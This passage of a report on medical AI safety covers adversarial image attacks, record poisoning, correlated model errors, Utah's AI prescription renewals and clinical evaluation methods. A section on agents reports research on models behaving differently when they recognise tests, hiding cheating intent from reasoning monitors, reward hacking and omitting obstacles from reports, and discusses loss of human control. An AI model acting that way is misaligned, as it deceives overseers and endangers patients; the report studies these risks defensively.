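Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that altered inputs could manipulate AI systems in three clinical fields. An attacker may want money rather than to hurt a patient. In a later article in *Science*, Finlayson and other researchers drew attention to billing and insurance, where altered data could support false claims. According to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, they knew of no such attack in healthcare at the time.

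Ordinary security is designed to keep outsiders away from the data, not to stop fraud by a clinic that is authorized to submit a scan but exaggerates the patient's illness to get paid. Banks and car insurers face dishonest customers too, so the motive isn't unique to medicine. But a false medical claim can also harm the patient if the invented illness stays in their record and another doctor treats it.

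People can now use image generators to create fake X-rays as well as alter real ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to sort real chest X-rays from synthetic ones. The radiologists identified 45.0% of the synthetic images, and only 30.2% of the most convincing set, while wrongly calling 7.6% of the real ones fake. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, readers with the same overall error rates would wrongly flag about 170 real X-rays for each fake they caught.

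Those radiologists knew that they were looking for fakes. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes an earlier study in which 17 radiologists spotted 41% of synthetic X-rays without a warning and 75% after one. Tracking where an image came from is a better defence than inspection. If a scanner adds a digital signature to each image, a computer can detect any later change, however realistic the result looks.

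### Leaked records and delayed updates

Patients can't replace a leaked psychiatric history or genome the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. Security breaches in healthcare affected more than 250 million people in 2024, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Most of the underlying weaknesses are unrelated to AI, but language models create new ways for data to leak. Goh and colleagues warn that attackers can extract earlier conversations from a chatbot that stores them, and recommend keeping each user's history separate.

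Training data can also compromise patients' privacy. Developers sometimes try to protect it with synthetic records, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that outsiders may still be able to work out whether a particular person's data were included when the records are only partly synthetic. Fully synthetic records seem to carry much less of this risk.

The usual remedy for a security flaw is a prompt software update, which is difficult when a machine is in use on patients. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical updates to their equipment, according to a company announcement reproduced in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). Clinical staff sometimes delay updates for fear of disrupting care. Siemens Healthineers has a contract to develop a tool for this problem, so it has an interest in stressing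 the delay, but the danger is real. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* recounts how the 2017 WannaCry attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in Britain, even though it was not aimed at healthcare.

A long delay is also becoming more dangerous because AI can now find flaws quickly. In October 2026, Google said its newest model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). The next month, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to break into a university server through a medical-imaging program, using a flaw that had no fix available.

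Updating every hospital at once is also dangerous, because one faulty update can disrupt many of them. This happened without any attack on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a product that the affected hospitals had all bought. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34.0%). Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

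### Why a second opinion can fail

Hospitals that use the same clinical model can fail together in a less visible way. Suppose that two readers each miss 5% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same cancer in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If both hospitals rely on the same model and it gives the same answer to the same scan, both miss the same 5%. Most real pairs of readers fall somewhere between. If each misses a share *q*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

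*q*² + ρ × *q* × (1 − *q*).

The table applies this to 10,000 patients with cancer. The first hospital misses 500 of them, and all 500 then seek a second opinion.

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Cancers the second hospital finds | Cancers both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 475 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 380 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 190 | 310 |
| 1 (same errors) | 0 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes missed cancers nearly five times as common as they would be with independent readers. When two hospitals agree, each result seems to the patient to confirm the other, and neither doctor may know that the other used the same software.

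However, "excess" agreement is easy to find if the baseline assumes that models err independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of excess depends on the baseline, because many models get the same difficult questions wrong, just as two doctors may both miss a tumour hidden behind a rib.

Researchers call reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture", and some doubt that it is as harmful as it sounds. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, for example by every employer. In medicine, the harm depends largely on how many patients get a second opinion. Suppose a shared model misses 3% of cancers and independent readers each miss 5%. The independent readers would miss fewer overall only if more than about 42% of the patients they missed at first went to another reader. A patient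 who sees only one doctor is better off with the more accurate model, even if every other hospital uses it.

Models in a team can also fail together because they read the same record. Sakib and colleagues found that most members of one team gave the same wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack, and in almost two-thirds when the record contained one false passage. Doctors often copy notes from one record to another, so a false statement could reach a second hospital that uses different software.

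### How many hospitals depend on the same suppliers

Evidence on vendor concentration is limited. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list dependence on vendors among the effects that "remain poorly quantified", and Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, names industry consolidation as one source of serious hacking risk. A single clinical model can be very widely used, as Epic's newer sepsis model is in 731 hospitals. During the CrowdStrike outage, the 299 hospitals whose record-system connections stopped responding belonged to 52 organisations, so failures spread through hospital groups as well as through suppliers.

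Two products with different names may be built on the same general model, so counting suppliers would probably understate the risk of shared failures. A hospital that wants an independent check needs to ask who sells a product and which model it is built on. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Bommasani and colleagues on whether systems with shared components fail the same people.

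### Which defences carry over

Much of general computer security applies to hospitals unchanged, because it works the same way whether a file contains a scan or an invoice. Hospitals can restrict what each program may read or change, verify users, digitally sign images, and track where models and data came from.

Other defences need changes because a hospital has to keep treating patients. Blocking a suspicious email does little harm, but a detector that blocks a suspicious record leaves the doctor without an answer, which can be dangerous. Limiting the number of requests is a standard protection against overload, and Goh and colleagues recommend giving essential health services priority when demand is high. Updates have to fit around patient care. The title of Zorz (2026) gives the alternative for a device that nobody can update: *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around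 it*. A hospital might, for example, cut the device off from most of its network.

Defences that judge content need the most medical knowledge. A general filter can detect an order to ignore previous instructions, but detecting that a plausible note contradicts the patient's test results requires medical knowledge. Protecting second opinions also takes clinical planning. The second hospital could use a model with a different origin, or have a doctor read the scan before seeing any software output, and it should record which model the first hospital used.

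Attacks and shared failures have the same causes in medicine as in other industries, but fraud, privacy rules and delayed updates make hospitals unusually exposed. The harm can be a dangerous prescription, an irreversible leak or the same missed diagnosis at hundreds of hospitals. Staff will notice when a system stops working, but they are much less likely to notice that a note in ordinary clinical language is false, or that a second opinion repeats the first one's error.

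## AI that acts on its own in care

A false note in a record, or an error that two hospitals share, harms a patient only when a person or program acts on it. Until recently, the one acting was nearly always a doctor or nurse, who had a chance to object. If the software sends the prescription itself, clinicians lose that chance or get it only after the patient has the drug.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. In 2019, Challen and colleagues still expected medical systems that act alone and keep learning to be a long way off. They were already wrong about systems acting alone, but their expectation about learning has held up better, at least for this product, because its software does not change as it screens patients.

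### What acts without a doctor's approval

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, long before a patient notices. With IDx-DR, a member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. It rejects photographs that are too poor to read. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people and reported a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 91%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 80 people unnecessarily. These errors do limited harm because the software only chooses between a referral and a later test. An unnecessary referral takes up an appointment, and a missed case can be caught a year later, although some patients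 will lose sight in the meantime or never come back.

Utah's prescription programme goes further, because the software can authorise treatment. Doctronic, a health chatbot company, lets residents renew some medicines for $4. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot confirms the user's identity, asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

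The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for the programme. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews every renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. Despite the publicity, doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the programme began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

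The state has meanwhile approved more ambitious projects. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that a second company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new pilots that could eventually provide treatment or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns that approval of one use quickly leads to others, and Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months.

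Agents that work inside hospital records could do much more, such as order tests, change doses and book appointments, but the evidence on them is thinner. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 300 tasks in a simulated record system, and the best model completed about 70%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a completion rate doesn't distinguish failing to place an order, which leaves a gap that someone may notice, from ordering the wrong drug, which starts a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, concludes that current evidence may support supervised use in selected workflows but does not justify autonomous prescribing.

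### How safe the Utah renewals have been

In May, Doctronic published results from its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the recommendations the first had disagreed with and agreed with the AI on about two-thirds of them, so at least one doctor approved 97%. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

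The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so their agreement is weak evidence about anything the AI failed to ask. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

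Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports later figures from the broadcaster KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Some of the others may have been transferred to a doctor, abandoned by the patient or made for drugs not on the list. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up a little over 2% of them.

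Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is reassuring but not strong evidence of safety. When nobody is harmed in *n* cases, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, or one in 200 for 600 renewals. Doctors were also there to stop doubtful renewals, so the results don't measure how safe the AI would be without them. The company can report only the harm it hears about, and a patient who has a bad reaction may call their own doctor instead.

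Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and 11 of the 14 signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in April, but it will not apply to the later phases.

The state's better argument is that the alternative to an AI renewal may be no medicine at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. Doctors covering for a colleague approve them from a queue, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A fair trial would compare the AI with that kind of care rather than with an unhurried appointment.

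But the American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board that a renewal can also be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. The office concedes that a patient's recent history matters most in long-term treatment, which is all the programme covers.

### One renewal from start to finish

An invented example shows what changes when software acts. A 74-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner that was on Utah's list in May 2026. Last month a hospital found a bleeding stomach ulcer and told him to stop taking apixaban. He misunderstood and now asks an AI agent for more. The agent can see which drugs pharmacies have dispensed but not the hospital's notes.

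| Step | What happens | Can anyone still undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The agent finds a valid prescription and no sign that the hospital stopped the drug | Yes, nothing has left the system |
| Questions | The man reports no bleeding, which is true this week, and doesn't mention the ibuprofen he buys without a prescription | Yes |
| Interaction check | The agent compares apixaban with his recorded drugs and finds no conflict | Yes |
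| Order | The agent sends a 90-day renewal to the pharmacy | Yes, with a phone call |
| Dispensing | The pharmacist sees a valid renewal and hands over the tablets | Only if someone reaches the man in time |
| Treatment | He takes the tablets, and the ulcer bleeds again | No, although doctors can treat the bleeding |
| Next renewal | The pharmacy record now shows a recent supply, so the next request looks more routine | The false picture stays until someone corrects it |

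If the AI had only drafted the renewal, a doctor with access to the hospital's notes could have stopped it before it reached the pharmacy, though one working quickly through a queue might have missed the problem too. When the AI acts on its own, no doctor has that chance, and the information missing from the system makes this worse. In a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

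The example also shows two ways in which errors can compound across steps. First, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each of seven steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 93% of the time. Second, as Qi and colleagues describe, a minor error early on can lead to serious actions later. The agent's only mistake here was to treat the prescription as current. It then carried out the interaction check and the order correctly, but those steps could not expose the mistake because they relied on the same incomplete record.

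The office's memorandum proposes safeguards that would break this chain at several points. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would ask about black stools, unusual bruising, recent procedures, and new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would first get a 30-day supply instead of a 90-day one, and would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The office also wants recent laboratory results on file before the drug is released.

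These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's advice on health records. The office recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it, partly because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office asks for laboratory tests for apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were both on the list. The case for requiring records for drugs like these looks stronger than the office acknowledges.

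Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI also does not have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, as a telehealth provider normally would. The man's own doctor might have trouble finding out why he was taking the drug again.

### Reviewing after the drug has gone out

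Utah's phases differ in when and how often doctors review the AI's renewals. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals, it gets 2% wrong, and a reviewing doctor recognises 60% of the errors.

| Review | Errors stopped before the pharmacy | Errors found later | Errors never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every renewal, beforehand | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Every renewal, afterwards | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| A 10% sample, afterwards | 0 | 12 | 188 |

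Reviewing every renewal afterwards finds as many errors as reviewing beforehand, but it helps only if someone reaches the patient before the drug does harm. That might work for a cholesterol tablet but not for a blood thinner. The state can review a sample to see whether the error rate is rising, but this protects hardly any of the patients who receive a wrong renewal.

Sources disagree about how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of them. The state describes a clinician review after each prescription, and Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, also describes a review of every decision. In the example, reviewing only the sample would leave errors undetected for 108 patients.

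Surgery leaves even less room for later review, since nobody can put back tissue that a machine has wrongly cut. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, expect AI in physical devices to take on some surgical tasks, and want surgeons to tell patients beforehand what the AI will do. They also advise hospitals to examine what kinds of error a system makes as well as how many. AI errors may be less regular than human ones, so staff who check where a tired colleague would usually err may miss them.

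### Test awareness, unreported obstacles and shortcuts

Researchers have found behaviours in general-purpose models that would matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. They observed these behaviours in general testing and training, not in clinical products, so their results don't show how often each would occur in a hospital, but the consequences there are fairly clear.

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and this awareness made covert actions less common. Tests of medical AI are often easy to recognise,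 because invented patients have tidy histories and no pages of copied notes. If a model asks more questions or refers more cases to a doctor when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how careful it is with real patients.

A hospital can reduce this risk by running the agent silently on real records, with its orders blocked. It can also compare how often the agent refers cases to a doctor before and after supervision ends. A sharp fall among similar patients would be a warning. The comparison would be harder to interpret in Utah, because one of Doctronic's founders has said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals when the doctors judge it too cautious.

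An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle that blocked its work. For example, it might write "renewal appropriate" without saying that it couldn't open the patient's kidney results. The summary would look complete to the doctor, and the missing check would be as hard to spot as the omissions in the NOHARM study.

Training can make agents more open. After Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, although part of the drop may have come from the model being more aware that it was being tested. When a drug is dangerous, a hospital shouldn't have to depend on the agent's honesty. The pharmacy software could block the release of apixaban unless a recent kidney result was on file, much as the Utah office proposes. This would work even if the agent didn't mention that the result was missing.

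Attempts to stop models from reward hacking, such as taking shortcuts in training, can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated often.

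Suppose a company rewards a renewal agent for completed requests. The agent might learn to ask "You haven't had any problems, have you?", because patients tend to say no and the request goes through. If the company then penalised reasoning that mentioned this trick, the agent might stop mentioning it but keep asking the question. A hospital that audits such an agent should therefore read what it asked and did, and treat its stated reasons as a supplement. The intensive care models that accumulated reward bonuses for keeping patients stable are evidence that AI models do learn shortcuts when trained on medical tasks, although those models never treated anyone.

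### Risks that no hospital can manage

Some AI researchers think the largest danger is that people could lose the ability to correct or shut down very capable AI systems, with consequences that might include human extinction. The argument isn't specific to healthcare. A system outside human control could injure patients by disrupting electricity, communications or the supply of drugs, even at a hospital that had never bought any AI. A hospital could do little to prevent this. It can't see how a developer trained a model or withdraw copies that run elsewhere, and its own evaluation may miss the problem if the model can detect that it is being tested. Doctors can overrule only the software used in their own hospital. On this view, only developers and governments can manage the risk.

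*AI Risks in Healthcare*, a trade summary of a 2025 article in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, offers a more medical version, in which today's problems grow into existential ones. Biased algorithms, for instance, could destroy public trust and lead to civil unrest or the collapse of institutions. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the biased cost algorithm affected a very large number of people and was followed only by a study and a partial correction. The summary also mentions engineered pathogens, which are a more direct route to catastrophe, but hospital safety rules would hardly address them.

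Hospitals' dependence on AI is a stronger connection to loss of control. If a government ever needed to shut down a widely used model quickly, hospitals that couldn't function without it would be among the best reasons to delay. Hospitals can't prevent a loss of control, but they can keep staff able to work without AI. The CrowdStrike outage showed that they have ordinary reasons to do this anyway.

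The usual reply is that attention to extinction draws effort away from patients who are being harmed now. Present harm is measurable, and much of it is cheap to reduce. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's independent review of its AI renewals relies on ten volunteer clinicians. A modest budget would pay for a better review. Speculation about a future catastrophe can also help a company avoid discussing its recent errors.

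The strength of this reply depends on whether the two efforts compete for the same people and money. They sometimes do, for example when a health ministry has one small AI team. But a nurse who reviews medication errors and a researcher who studies control of advanced models could seldom swap jobs, and some work serves both purposes. A method that makes agents report obstacles, for example, would protect a patient on apixaban and help people supervise much more powerful systems. The reply gives hospitals a good reason to concentrate on the harm they can prevent, but it doesn't justify governments ignoring the larger risk, since present harm to patients has no bearing on how likely a loss of control is.

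These failures have general causes, since an agent in a bank could also act on incomplete records or hide an obstacle. The harm is often greater in medicine because nobody can take back a dose the way a bank can reverse a payment. The chance of catching an error in time depends above all on whether the check comes before the action, and Utah's plan moves the check to after the action.

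## Which safety methods work in clinical settings

Clinicians will miss some of an AI's errors, and a system that acts on its own may give them no chance to object. Developers, hospitals and regulators therefore need other ways to check whether a system is safe. Some methods come from AI research, others from medicine or engineering. Each covers only part of the path from a fault in a model to an injury, so a system can do well on one test and still harm patients.

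### From a model's fault to an injured patient

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide this path into five stages and propose a check at each. The table shows how one error moves through the stages. The second-stage error is a real one that reviewers found in Kenya, but the rest of the example is invented.

| Stage | Example | What a hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the data or design | The training text mostly describes patients near sea level | Whether the data and the target suit its patients |
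| AI behaviour | The model calls a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres up | Accuracy on local patients |
| Human response | A busy clinician accepts the warning | How often staff follow wrong advice |
| Decision or effect on the service | The clinic sends the patient to hospital for tests | Referrals, waiting times and workload |
| Harm | The patient pays for needless tests, and a sicker patient waits longer | Injuries and near misses per use |

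An error can stop at any stage, for example if the clinician knows what is normal at that altitude and ignores the warning. Harm can also start late in the path, even when the AI is correct. Suppose a screening tool correctly raises referrals from 100 to 150 a week, but the specialist clinic can see only 110 patients. The queue grows by 40 a week, and after ten weeks a new patient waits almost four weeks, a delay that testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal.

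Sebin and Karaman Sebin have not tested their scheme in a hospital. It is still useful for seeing what each safety method leaves out.

### Harmful advice and patient outcomes in Kenya

The two Kenyan studies of AI advice in primary care followed a language model through most of these stages. Penda Health runs the 16 clinics, which are in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In 2024 the clinics added a button to their record system that sent consultation notes to GPT-4o and returned its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations.

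The physicians considered 37 of the 115 consultations with harmful recommendations a major safety concern. The advice reached the final notes in 67 cases, and clinicians had followed it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result. Safety concerns were more common in the clinicians' own first notes, appearing in 547 of them (37%) before the AI gave any advice.

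Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, but the AI's advice led them to reduce the risk in only 22% of the notes that had a safety concern. This gap may reflect clinicians keeping to their original plans rather than following bad advice more readily than good. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician may have "adopted" that advice just by leaving the plan unchanged, and reluctance to change plans would also explain why so much good advice had no effect.

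In 362 consultations, the AI gave helpful advice but the clinician carried on with a risky plan. Removing every harmful recommendation the AI made would have kept at most 67 of them out of the notes. Getting clinicians to use the good advice might therefore have done more for safety than improving the model.

Penda later revised the tool so that it checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. To test whether it helped patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjusting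 for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated fewer failures with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

In the first study, harmful advice reached the notes in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations. If one in ten of those cases had ended in treatment failure, there would have been almost five more failures per 1,000, well outside the trial's range. So either the harmful advice rarely injured anyone within two weeks, or the good advice prevented about as many failures as the bad advice caused. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and the change in the tool may also account for part of the gap.

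The trial was too small to rule out rare injuries. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the AI, but with about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the true rate of AI-caused events could still be as high as one in 1,560. The same clinics held 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024. If they had used the AI in all of them, that rate would mean about 50 serious events caused by the AI in those three months. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

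### Benchmarks and adversarial testing

Benchmarks come from machine learning research. They are inexpensive to run, and a developer can repeat them after every update, so they are a good way to reject weak models and detect when a new version is worse. They are much weaker evidence that a model will help patients, because they measure only the AI's behaviour.

Most studies of clinical language models don't use data from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Exam-style tasks were used in 1,704 of them, simulated situations in 1,857, and real patient data in 1,048. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample of fewer than 30. A language model helped with the review, so the counts may be slightly off, but the imbalance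 is too large for small errors to reverse it.

Some newer benchmarks cover more of what clinicians do. *Accountability for large language models in health care* describes MedHELM, which has 121 tasks in areas such as writing notes and communicating with patients. MedHELM's results suggest that a near-perfect score on a licensing exam does not make a model ready for this kind of work.

A clinical benchmark also has to suit the place where staff will use the model. In Kenya, GPT-4o read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". An American exam would be unlikely to expose that mistake. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with local clinicians on 507 Kenyan cases. Physicians rated the answers without knowing who or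 what had written them, on criteria that included safety and fit with local conditions.

How a benchmark scores answers matters as much as which cases it includes. In the first Kenyan study, reviewers judged that all but 14 of the AI's 1,469 answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers must have passed that test. A benchmark that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed them, which is a good reason to score individual harmful actions and omissions, as NOHARM does.

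Adversarial testing, which AI safety adopted from computer security, means searching for inputs that make a system fail. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a single error from a failure mode, which is an error that recurs under particular conditions. It also discusses "inhuman errors", such as an AI missing a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would be unlikely to miss. Reviewers who test only the cases that doctors find difficult may never discover these errors.

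The testing procedure works in medicine without much change, although someone with clinical knowledge has to write the cases. The cases should include deliberate attacks as well as ordinary problems, such as a false detail that a colleague has copied into the notes or a patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis. A test that triggers a failure proves that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate how many patients are in danger.

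### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. In medicine, it has helped developers find faults, such as the asthma rule, more than it has protected clinicians from wrong advice.

Festor and colleagues also used interpretability to study doctors. They trained models to predict when doctors had made one of the four dangerous decisions about sepsis treatment, then applied SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Doctors were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may have been their reason. Patients who got the maximum dose of vasopressor despite high blood pressure tended to pass a lot of urine, but that could have been a result of the high pressure. SHAP can find such patterns, but a clinician has to judge whether they explain the doctors' decisions.

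*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that scientists do not fully understand how some widely prescribed drugs work, and have sometimes been wrong about the mechanism. Doctors can still use such drugs with confidence if trials show that they help. By the same reasoning, a hospital could accept a model with good trial results even if nobody can explain how it works.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that software changes after a trial, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If researchers could look inside a model and confirm that an update had not changed the important parts of its reasoning, hospitals would need fewer new trials. That would be a valuable clinical use of interpretability, but it is not yet an established method.

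### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from engineering, and industries such as nuclear power and rail rely on them. Researchers at the University of York adapted them to machine learning as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Festor and colleagues applied this method to the AI Clinician.

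Developers using AMLAS identify what could go wrong in the whole system of care before they consider the model's accuracy. They turn each hazard into a requirement for the model, test the model against it, and change the model if it fails. They keep a record that links every requirement to its hazard, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. The table arranges part of the work on the AI Clinician in this way.

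| Part of the argument | AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Recommending doses of fluid and vasopressor for intensive care patients with sepsis |
| Hazard | Very low blood pressure goes untreated, which can cause organ failure and death |
| Requirement | If mean blood pressure is below 55, avoid recommending no vasopressor with 20 ml or less of fluid an hour |
| Evidence | On past records, the retrained system made this recommendation less often than doctors did |
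| Known gap | Doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure |

This is only part of a safety case, because these recommendations can become rarer and still be too common. A complete safety case would also cover how many are acceptable and why, and what happens when a doctor disagrees with the advice or follows it while tired. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

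Hospitals need a different division of labour from most engineering projects, because the developer can supply evidence about the model but can't know how many nurses a ward has at night or how quickly its laboratory works. The hospital therefore has to complete the safety argument with evidence about its own patients and staff, and both sides have to revisit it after a model update.

A safety case can also create false confidence. The people who write it usually want to sell or use the system, and they may stop looking for hazards once the argument seems complete. In Kenya, a developer could have built a persuasive case on the finding that 99% of answers followed local guidelines. Having an outside reviewer look for flaws in the argument would be a sensible precaution.

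### Clinical trials

Randomised trials, a method from medicine, compare what happens to patients, so their results include the effects of staff who ignore good advice and of services that can't cope with extra referrals. Only 19 (0.4%) of the 4,609 studies of clinical language models that Chen and colleagues found were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. The evidence is stronger for some software that reads medical images, such as the breast-screening software tested in the large Swedish trial.

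Many AI trials are also too small to provide much evidence about harm. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found a median of 335 participants across 19 trials. If half the participants in a trial of that size used the AI and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 56. Kale and colleagues found in preliminary searches that trial reports often did not mention adverse events.

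Trials of AI need to record some things that drug trials can ignore, especially how staff respond to the AI's advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of decision support, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it. If such a study finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the advice was poor or the staff ignored it.

The Kenyan trial did better by having physicians review 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. They considered 91.8% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged that clinicians had responded wrongly in 71.6% of the cases. Most clinicians had followed only part of the advice. The human response was evidently a weaker stage than the AI's behaviour, which comparing treatment failures alone would not have shown.

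Researchers can also define in advance what counts as an AI error. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* is the plan for a trial with heart bypass patients. It will count as an error if the chatbot raises no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication, or if it repeatedly raises alerts about a patient who is not getting worse. An independent board will review safety after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the patients have enrolled, so it can notice a pattern before the trial ends.

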